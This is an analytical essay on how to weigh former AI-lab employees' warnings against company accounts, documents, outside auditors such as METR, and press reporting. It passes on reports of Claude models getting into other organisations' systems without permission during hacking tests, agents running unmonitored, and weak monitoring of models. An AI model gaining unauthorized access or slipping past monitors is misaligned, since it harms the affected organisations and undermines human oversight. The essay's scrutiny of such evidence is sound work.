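Wealthy donors also fund both sides of the political debate over AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an accusation that campaigns about AI risk were promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. It noted that two of the AI safety movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested early in the company. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative public feeling about AI. But Sacks had recently launched an AI super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to another super PAC, Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI regulation.

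Nearly everyone in this debate has some motive, including a company that denies a former employee's claims, so a reader who consistently dismissed people for having one would have almost nobody left to believe. It is more useful to ask how much a given motive would affect a given claim. A desire for attention could easily lead someone to exaggerate how worried their colleagues were, but it is less likely to make them invent a dated meeting that six other people attended.

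### Costly signals and two equity decisions

Speakers can sometimes show sincerity through a costly signal, an act such as giving up equity that a sincere speaker is more willing to perform than an insincere one. But even an expensive act doesn't help readers tell the two apart if an insincere speaker would gain just as much from it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker is sincere, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a sincere person in that position would give up the money 10% of the time, and an insincere one only 1% of the time. If the speaker gives it up, the odds of sincerity rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%. The reader has still learned almost nothing about whether the speaker is correct, because people have made enormous sacrifices for false beliefs.

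Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 is a strong example. By his own account, he expected to lose shares that made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept them in the end, but that doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose them when he decided.

Kokotajlo's decision is strongest as evidence that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI above a very large sum of money. Someone planning to make up bad stories for attention would probably have found a cheaper way to do it. But he was already a professional forecaster with strong views about AI when he joined, so his sacrifice doesn't show that those views came from what he saw at OpenAI.

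Coxon's decision is harder to interpret. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still owned equity in OpenAI. Axios contrasted him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested.

He gave up less than Kokotajlo was prepared to in one respect, because he had not yet earned the Anthropic shares. Their potential value also isn't publicly known. But someone who only wanted fame could have waited until November, collected the shares and posted the same warning. Leaving earlier made sense only if he thought the message was urgent, couldn't stand to continue the work, or expected much less attention later. The last reason is compatible with seeking publicity, so his early departure isn't conclusive evidence of sincerity.

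Coxon's OpenAI shares may be the better evidence. He criticised both companies and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Such a ban would probably lower the value of any lab's shares, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. But the effect of one person's posts on OpenAI's value was hard to predict, so speaking out probably cost him less than it first seems.

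### The dispute over Coxon's motives

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, published the most detailed case against the popular version of Coxon's story a week after the resignation. He granted that Coxon had real technical ability and that his fears seemed "heartfelt". His complaint was that the media had presented a long-standing believer as a programmer who became alarmed by his work. Goertzel made these allegations:

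- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel took this from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings.
- He timed the resignation for maximum effect, with help from an effective altruist network that knew how to attract media attention.
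- He planned to move into advocacy. Goertzel pointed out that Coxon had told TIME he hoped to do work similar to that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Coxon stated his plans on the record. The claim about the scholarship reaches Goertzel's readers third-hand, and he called the exact figure "online gossip at this point" because the records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. The claim about Newspeak House concerns the institution's funding, so it is little evidence of what one fellow believed. Goertzel inferred the timing from Coxon's background and hedged it with a drawn-out "probably".

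Lambert, by contrast, thought Coxon had "stumbled into this new powder keg" without any idea of what was about to happen. Neither writer had watched Coxon plan the resignation. Dated messages between Coxon and anyone who helped him would be far better evidence than either man's interpretation.

Pirate Wires, a technology publication founded by Mike Solana, a long-time executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, also reported that a public relations firm was involved. The timing matters most. If the firm was working on the announcement before 8 September, that would support Goertzel's view that the publicity was planned. If it became involved afterwards, that may only show that a 27-year-old needed help handling phone calls after getting over 100 million views.

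Coxon answered the charge of a stunt mostly by talking about money. He had posted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good reply to people who thought he was secretly advertising Anthropic, but he could still have had a publicist or a plan, since people can want publicity for a cause without expecting to profit.

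However, coordinated publicity does not make a claim false. Labs use communications staff for every major launch, and someone issuing a warning would want a large audience whether it was true or false, so a publicist's involvement is little evidence either way. It does show that the campaign produced part of the reaction, and that supporters who joined through it aren't independent witnesses.

If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon's judgment that the labs are irresponsible deserves less weight, because he might have reached it wherever he worked. What he reported hearing from colleagues would be much less affected, since Evan Hubinger had publicly backed him by the next morning (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon also told TIME that no single breakthrough made him leave, which fits with his having worried for a long time.

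The theories about who benefited conflict with one another. Moskovitz's foundation supposedly paid for Coxon's scholarship, and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. This connection fits equally well with Coxon promoting Anthropic and with a donor's network attacking it, so it can't help a reader choose between the two theories.

Coxon's critics have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of the attacks on former employees, and that some tabloid stories looked as if they might have been planted. He conceded that well-funded groups were also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Johnston founded an AI watchdog, The Midas Project, so he isn't neutral, and his suspicion about planted stories needs the same kind of proof as Goertzel's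 suspicion about timing. Obsolete went further and called the theories about Coxon conspiracy theories, but that doesn't show whether Coxon had worked with a publicist.

### The petition from people who stayed

One way to check for selection is to look at people who didn't leave. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which appears to be the July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand staff at top AI companies asked for slower development. They hadn't resigned, so resentment about leaving can't explain why they signed. Many probably owned OpenAI shares, which might be worth less if development slowed.

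The petition, which drew 394 signatures, came out about two months before Coxon's posts, so his publicity can't have caused it. It is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI development extended well beyond the few people who quit in public.

It is less clear how many OpenAI employees agreed with the petition. The company had about 1,700 employees in late 2024 and has grown since, so fewer than a quarter of its staff signed. If it had 5,000 by July 2026, for example, the share would be about 8%. Those who didn't sign could include people who disagreed, people who agreed but feared for their careers, and people who never open petitions.

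The signatures weren't independent, either. People are more likely to sign when their friends have, and signing with hundreds of others is much safer than resigning alone, so 394 signatures are much weaker evidence than 394 separate warnings. The number also doesn't fit the model above, whose rates describe people who come forward individually.

An earlier letter shows how much the signers' interests matter. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, a much larger share of the staff than signed the 2026 petition. But a sale of employee shares was at stake and colleagues were urging one another to sign, so the letter is weak evidence about how well Altman had run the company. Signing the 2026 petition went against most signers' financial interests, so it is stronger evidence of what they believed, even though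 fewer people signed.

The petition is evidence only of its signers' opinions. A signature on a request for slower development doesn't confirm that anyone skipped a test or misled the public. The number who sign the next petition will also be hard to compare with the 394 who signed this one. If Korbak and colleagues are right that their dismissal frightened the people who remained, fewer employees would sign even if more were worried.

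### Who exposes wrongdoing, and do rewards attract false claims?

Corporate fraud offers better data than AI labs, because investigators often find out later what happened. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

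Speaking often damaged employees' careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Their claims had mostly held up. So a critic's dismissal or unhappy departure isn't much of a reason to doubt the original claim, since bad treatment can result from speaking as well as motivate it.

The 17% is a share of known frauds, so it doesn't measure how often employees who see fraud speak up. The same researchers later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If that is roughly right, large companies can hide serious wrongdoing for years while many insiders say nothing in public, which is another reason not to be reassured by silence.

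Dyck, Morse and Zingales also studied financial rewards for whistleblowers. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the stronger incentives led to more frivolous suits. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

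Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the worry about meritless claims more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used court decisions that made False Claims Act rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Stronger incentives came with more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a higher share of cases that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. These results count against the worry, because the average case should have become weaker if bigger rewards mainly attracted opportunists.

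A laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) gives sceptics some support. Participants played managers, employees and prosecutors, and employees could protect themselves from dismissal by reporting misconduct. When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports but also more false ones, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Requiring evidence before granting protection reduced the problem.

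These findings suggest that a whistleblower's hope to gain from a claim isn't a good reason to dismiss it, at least when someone will check it. A person who files a False Claims Act suit must give the government the evidence, and usually gets nothing if the case fails. But a former lab employee who posts a warning online may get followers, invitations and a job in advocacy long before anyone finds out whether the warning was right. The results apply better to a former employee who reports a specific breach to a regulator than to one who predicts a catastrophe on a podcast.

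## Checking claims against company accounts, documents and outside examiners

Checking a claim requires corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the original speaker. To find it, a reader can suppose the claim is true and ask what records the event would have left and who would have them now. If staff skipped a safety test before a release, there should be a plan that lists the test, a set of results without it, and a message approving the release anyway. Labs keep such records private, so an outsider's failure to find them is only weak evidence against the claim. The evidence against it is much stronger if a regulator demands the records and receives a full set of results, including those from the test.

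News reports that repeat the same company statement don't corroborate it, though they can appear to. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) both reported why OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both quoted the same company post on X, so a reader of both articles still had only one statement from OpenAI.

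### Documents from the time

Emails, memos and contracts written at the time are useful because later events can't change them. The best ones carry out an action, as a signed contract does when it imposes a restriction, whereas a memo only describes something and its writer may have been wrong. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements narrowed so quickly once Vox published them because the agreements themselves contained the restrictions people were arguing about.

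People can also leak documents selectively. Suppose staff at a careful lab and a reckless lab each write 10,000 messages about safety in a year, and out of context 0.5% of the careful lab's messages sound alarming, compared with 5% of the reckless lab's. That is 50 messages at the careful lab and 500 at the reckless one, so a critic with access to either could easily find three to publish. Three messages chosen this way have a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means they barely help readers tell which kind of lab wrote them. If someone instead drew 20 messages at random and exactly three were alarming, the ratio would be about 455 in favour of the reckless lab. Companies can also select, by releasing only their most careful messages.

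The writer of an internal document may also expect outsiders to read it. On 7 October, six days after news of the dismissals broke, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI then gave the memo to NPR. The research leader knew that the dispute was already public, so the memo adds little to the company's public denial, though it is good evidence of what managers wanted staff to believe. The three researchers' letter has the same weakness, since they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and then posted it on X.

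### Company statements and safety reports

A company has an interest in looking good, but it also has records that a former employee can no longer see. Its denial is most useful as evidence when it is specific and someone checked those records first. A press officer who denies a story within hours may not have had time to check them. Microsoft's inaccurate denial about its Bing tests in India, for example, could have been a lie or a failure to ask the right team.

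A company can search its own records and still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

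Suppose an employee had left in early August and said there were more than three incidents. The claim would have been correct even though it contradicted Anthropic's public account, which was probably sincere. The wider search is much better evidence than the first search. But Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, so an outside check of a sample would still be useful.

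Companies sometimes give different accounts of the same departure. In January 2026 Mira Murati, who runs the AI company Thinking Machines, told staff that the company had dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a report that Fortune (2026) relayed. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who was hiring Zoph, wrote that he had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday. Both accounts could be true. Simo presumably learned about the Monday conversation from Zoph, in which case her account doesn't corroborate his. A dated dismissal letter would establish the order of events but might not show the reason for the dismissal.

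Safety reports are more detailed than press statements, and companies sometimes admit embarrassing things in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that Anthropic had let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

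Companies have little reason to invent damaging facts about themselves, so an admission is strong evidence. If a former Anthropic employee said that agents had run without monitoring, a reader could rely on the report for the general point and would need the employee only for details. Reassurances are weaker evidence because readers can't see what the company left out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies don't yet make structured, standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even complete access to a lab's files might not show whether a worried employee or a reassuring executive was right about that risk.

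Anthropic's share prospectus, filed with US regulators in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), is another kind of company record. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason not to lie in one but also gives its lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is therefore much weaker evidence of a real problem than the admission about the filter.

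Other staff can fill some of the gaps, especially people who were at the same meeting but have different interests, such as a manager who stayed and still owns shares. If that manager confirms a critic's account, friendship or a shared grievance is unlikely to be the reason. But current staff risk their jobs by talking, so their silence shows very little.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

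Outside examiners can read records that the public can't, and they have less at stake than the company or the former employee. But the company usually decides what they may see and publish. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports under different terms, so comparing those reviews can show how much the terms matter.

Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts, along with other internal material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It did much the same for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in which METR also assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing passages from the public version.

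In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company's conclusion can therefore be right even if the evidence it gives is weak, and the same is true of a former employee's.

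In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

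METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, though mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. As models become more capable, an argument that depends on their limits will get weaker.

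The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every published sentence was true.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. But withholding failures distorts the public picture just as much whether the motive is security or embarrassment. Readers should expect the unpublished evidence about a lab's defences to be somewhat less favourable than the published evidence, without assuming that the lab is hiding a scandal.

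The public can't inspect the examples either, so METR's description of them is also testimony. METR read them first-hand and has a reputation for accuracy to protect, but it depends on labs for future access, which gives it a reason to be polite. Its criticism is therefore more credible than its praise. METR would also probably have missed any problem that Anthropic's staff failed to notice or left out of the internal report.

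METR got much more access soon afterwards. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. According to the article's headline, Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

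Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material. Its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

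Examiners with this much access could test many former employees' claims, including Mrinank Sharma's, and former employees could help them decide where to look.

### The dispute over three firings

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

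The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three and cited their handling of sensitive information. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep bringing in outside auditors, preserve monitorability and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it supported these recommendations. The table lists what the two sides still dispute.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account | Records that could settle it |
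|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak mishandle his contact with METR? | Managers told him that the way he communicated with METR was the reason, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | His messages, which METR should also have, and any notes from the dismissal meeting |
| Did Balesni share company secrets? | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed | All three broke policy more than once | The files before and after he edited them, and his messages to managers |
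| Did Wang misuse an executive's email account? | She had access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | No details | Her request to IT, the account's access log and her message to the executive |
| Were the rules clear? | Staff were still developing policies during the Hugging Face investigation | The three broke "clear policies" | Dated versions of the policies |
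| Did they leak to The Information? | None of them was the source of its article about less monitorable models | No public accusation | OpenAI's leak investigation, if it held one |
| Did they share a board-level memo? | They heard this only as a rumour, and OpenAI never raised it with them | No public accusation | The memo's access and sharing history |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | The stated reasons were a pretext, and the company punished them for putting safety first | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | The investigation report, the date the investigation began, and how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

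Neither side has published any of these records. Forlini reported that OpenAI had found a "pattern of misconduct" but had not disclosed specific reasons. The researchers have published only their own descriptions. They may have no choice, because the emails and IT requests that might support those descriptions are on OpenAI's computers.

The evidence is strongest on what the managers said, and a reader can be fairly confident that contact with outsiders was among the reasons OpenAI gave. Korbak and Balesni each wrote that when OpenAI dismissed them, it objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's first story had already mentioned alleged sharing with such a group. The researchers say they didn't tell the media about their firings. If that is true, the newspaper learned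 of this reason from someone else a week before they spoke. OpenAI also told NPR that the problem went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of it, although the wording is NPR's paraphrase.

The same statement to NPR doesn't rule out other misconduct that the researchers didn't mention. They may have left it out, or OpenAI may never have told them about it. Wang says she opened a sensitive email meant for somebody else, which doesn't help her case. People rarely invent such admissions, so she probably did open it, and the question is whether she did so by accident.

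Wang's case would also be the easiest to settle. If she asked IT to remove her access before she opened the email, the request should be dated. The access log might show how many messages she opened. An outside reviewer could probably check both in an afternoon without revealing what the email said.

The accounts of whether OpenAI had clear rules may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have had a clear policy on confidential information for years and still not have decided what staff could tell METR during an unprecedented investigation. Dated policies and any messages in which managers approved particular exchanges would help clarify this. Balesni says he discussed his cross-company work with directors and senior executives at OpenAI and believed they supported it. If so, they could confirm or deny that part of his account.

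Motive is the hardest claim to check. OpenAI could have dismissed the researchers for real violations that it would have overlooked in someone less outspoken, so proof that they broke a rule wouldn't refute their claim that it was a pretext. If they were shown to have broken no rule, OpenAI's explanation would be much less credible, but that still wouldn't show that the company dismissed them for caring about safety. Comparing their treatment with that of other staff would be more informative. If OpenAI usually responds to similar mistakes with a warning, the case for a pretext becomes strong.

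METR could confirm what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have promised OpenAI confidentiality, and it isn't neutral, because it wants to keep working with the company. Redwood Research has a similar problem, since it also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A better reviewer would be someone with no stake in working with OpenAI, who could read the investigation file and publish a short conclusion. OpenAI's board could arrange this without releasing any secrets.

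The letter includes a forecast that readers can check later. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. Sam Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and OpenAI said in October that it still intended to. If evaluators get that access, the fear was wrong, though this wouldn't show that the dismissals were fair.

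### How earlier claims turned out

Some older claims are now easier to judge, including two from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. That June Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He also said he had written a memo about OpenAI's poor security and shared it with board members after a major security incident.

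Jan Leike's complaint that the Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power can be compared with a public promise. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The promise was vague enough that Leike's complaint could be true even if OpenAI hadn't technically broken its word. If the company planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years, the team could still have been short of it when Leike left in May 2024. But OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, so the team was no longer there to receive computing power in those later years.

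The table also includes Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint to Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and a safety executive's dispute with OpenAI in February 2026. The radio station KFGO relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had fired the executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT.

| Claim | Speaker and vantage point | Company's first response | What emerged |
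|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without a joint safety board's approval | Kokotajlo at OpenAI, second-hand | Microsoft denied using an OpenAI model | **Partly confirmed.** Microsoft later acknowledged testing GPT-4, according to Madhyamam, but that doesn't settle whether the board had approved it |
| The Superalignment team struggled to get computing power | Leike, the team's leader, first-hand | Altman said the company had more to do, but gave no figures | **Mostly supported.** Unnamed people told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20% |
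| OpenAI had a major security incident and its security was poor | Aschenbrenner, first-hand about his memo and second-hand about the incident | OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident before he joined, and disputed his view of its security | **Incident confirmed.** The New York Times reported that a hacker stole details from an internal staff forum in early 2023, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models |
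| OpenAI was discouraging research on AGI risks | Kokotajlo, partly first-hand | No response to Fortune | **Partly supported.** Miles Brundage gave publishing limits as one reason for leaving two months later |
| OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a harmless document | Aschenbrenner, first-hand about what he shared | OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal | **Unresolved** |
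| OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing a safety executive was false | The executive, first-hand about her own conduct | OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague | **Unresolved.** She called this "absolutely false", as KFGO reported |
| Google fell behind in AI because staff went home early and worked remotely | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive who had left years before | He withdrew the claim before a reply mattered | **Withdrawn.** Schmidt said in August 2024 that he had misspoken about working hours |
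| AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton in 2016, then working part-time at Google, an expert on AI but not on hospitals | None, since the claim wasn't about Google | **Failed.** Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly |
| A staff letter about a dangerous discovery helped to cause Altman's firing in 2023 | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, vantage point unknown | OpenAI declined to comment | **Probably false.** A law firm's review for OpenAI and the former director Helen Toner both gave other reasons |

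The last case shows how useful it is when people with opposing interests agree. OpenAI paid for the law firm's review, so the review alone would be weak evidence. But Toner had voted to remove Altman and criticised him publicly afterwards. If a dangerous discovery had influenced the board, she would have had good reason to mention it, but she talked about a loss of trust instead.

The claims that held up best were about specific events or resources, including two that the speakers knew only second-hand. The three that failed were a forecast and two explanations of why something had happened. Both disputes about why OpenAI dismissed someone remain unresolved, which suggests the argument over Korbak, Wang and Balesni could also stay open for years.

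Microsoft's initial denial was wrong. OpenAI's initial reply about the security incident was partly useful because it established that the incident happened before Aschenbrenner joined, so he hadn't seen it himself.

These nine cases can't show how often former employees are right, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample, and six of them are about OpenAI. Two of the three failures came from people who hadn't recently left a lab, because it is hard to find a former employee's first-hand report that has been clearly disproved in public. Such reports may usually be true, or false ones may rarely be publicly disproved.

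Suppose former employees make 100 checkable claims and half are true. Reporters and courts eventually confirm 40% of the true ones, or 20 claims. They publicly refute only 10% of the false ones, or 5, because a company that could disprove a claim may not want to open its files, and few editors want a story about something that didn't happen. So 80% of the 25 settled claims are true, although only half of the original 100 were. Settled claims could also make the speakers look less accurate than they were, if confidentiality kept many true claims from being confirmed.

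A fairer test would choose the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. Someone could collect every public statement by people who left the major labs in 2026, record the specific factual claims and the companies' replies, and check each claim again in 2028. Unresolved claims would have to stay in the count, since they would probably be the largest group.

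## How journalists verify and present former employees' claims

Most people learn of a former employee's claim from a news story. The reporter often knows things that readers don't, such as who an unnamed source is or what an internal document contains. Readers therefore depend on the reporter to check the claim well and to explain what the checks established.

### A reporter's procedure

Suppose a former employee tells a reporter that a lab skipped a required safety test before a release. Newsrooms differ in the details, but a careful reporter would do roughly the following:

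1. Confirm who the person is. A contract, an old work email or a former colleague can establish the job, the team and the dates.
2. Agree on terms before the person says anything important. "On the record" means the reporter can quote them by name. "On background" usually means the reporter can publish the information but describes the person's job instead of naming them. "Off the record" means the reporter can't publish it.
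3. Ask how the person knows, separately for each claim.
4. Ask for documents and check that they are genuine, for example by comparing them with a copy from somebody else.
5. Find a second source, and ask where that person learned it. If the answer is "from the first source", the reporter still has only one.
6. Put the specific claim to the company and give it time to look at its records.
7. Choose wording that matches the evidence. "The lab skipped the test" commits the outlet to the claim. "Two people who worked on the release said the lab skipped the test" tells readers who is vouching for it.

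The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories many other outlets republish, has public rules for using unnamed sources. The information must be vital to the story, can't be opinion or speculation, and must be unavailable on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know the information directly. A manager has to know who the source is, and AP normally wants more than one source. The story should explain why the source wanted anonymity.

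Under these rules, AP could publish an unnamed person's account of the skipped test but not that person's view that managers were reckless. That seems right for testimony about labs, because an opinion is of little use to readers who don't know whose it is.

AP also requires reporters to try to reach anyone a story shows in a bad light, and to disclose in the story if they can't. Its first report on Jacob Coxon's resignation, as published by Fortune, stated that Coxon had not answered messages and that neither company had immediately responded, so readers could tell that the account of his views came only from his posts.

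### Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020). She spent three days at its office and did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former staff, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. She also obtained internal documents. Her main findings had different kinds of support:

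| Finding | Basis | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expected staff to uphold its charter, and expected more of them at higher grades | An internal spreadsheet of expectations for each grade | Strong evidence of the policy, weaker evidence of how managers applied it |
| OpenAI planned its messages to outside AI researchers partly to gain political influence | An internal strategy document | Strong evidence of the plan |
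| OpenAI was secretly working on a system trained on images, text and other data | Unnamed people | Readers couldn't check it then, but OpenAI announced models that combined images and text in January 2021 |
| The company was much less open than its public image | Interviews, with some support from the documents | An inference that depends on how much openness one expects |

The last finding gained support five years later. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) quoted an email that Sam Altman sent to staff after the profile came out. He thought the article was bad for OpenAI, but he called its point about the gap between the company's image and reality "a fair criticism". Altman had a strong incentive to tell his staff that the article was wrong, so his private concession is better evidence than another critic's agreement would be.

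The book draws on over 300 interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI staff. In a note on her methods, Hao wrote that she put emails and messages in quotation marks only if she had a copy or they appeared in a lawsuit, with one exception that she marked. She reconstructed dialogue from recordings, notes and people's memories. She or her fact-checkers usually asked people to repeat remembered quotations months later, to see whether their versions changed. For scenes and numbers, she required confirmation from at least two people, from notes or documents made at the time, or, in a few cases, from other media reports.

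Under these rules, a quoted email in the book is stronger evidence than a quoted conversation. The repeat interviews would have exposed people who were improvising, but someone can misremember a conversation the same way every time. Two people who attended the same meeting may also have discussed it since and settled on a shared version.

Despite its verification rules, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* greatly overstated how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use compared with local residents. The ratio was at least a thousand times too high, mainly because of a confusion between litres and cubic metres. The writer Andy Masley noticed the mistake in 2025, and Hao acknowledged it. An outsider could find this error because the figures were public. If Hao had made a similar mistake about a confidential OpenAI document, probably only OpenAI could have pointed it out.

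### Readers' trust in unnamed sources

Experiments suggest that readers tend to find stories with unnamed sources less credible. Sternadori and Thorson found this in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), and Pjesivac and Rui (2014) found it among both American and Chinese readers. But Smith (2007) called the effect "not certain" in the title of his study. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American adults said unnamed sources were acceptable only in special cases, 15% said they were always acceptable, and 18% said they never were.

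These studies measured whether people believe such stories, not whether they should. Anonymity makes both lying and telling the truth safer. In the earlier example, a reader gave a 20% chance that the test had been skipped, and a named former employee's statement raised it to 71%. Suppose anonymity raises the chance that someone speaks up from 30% to 50% if the claim is true, and from 3% to 6% if it is false. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to about 8, and the reader ends up at 68% instead of 71%.

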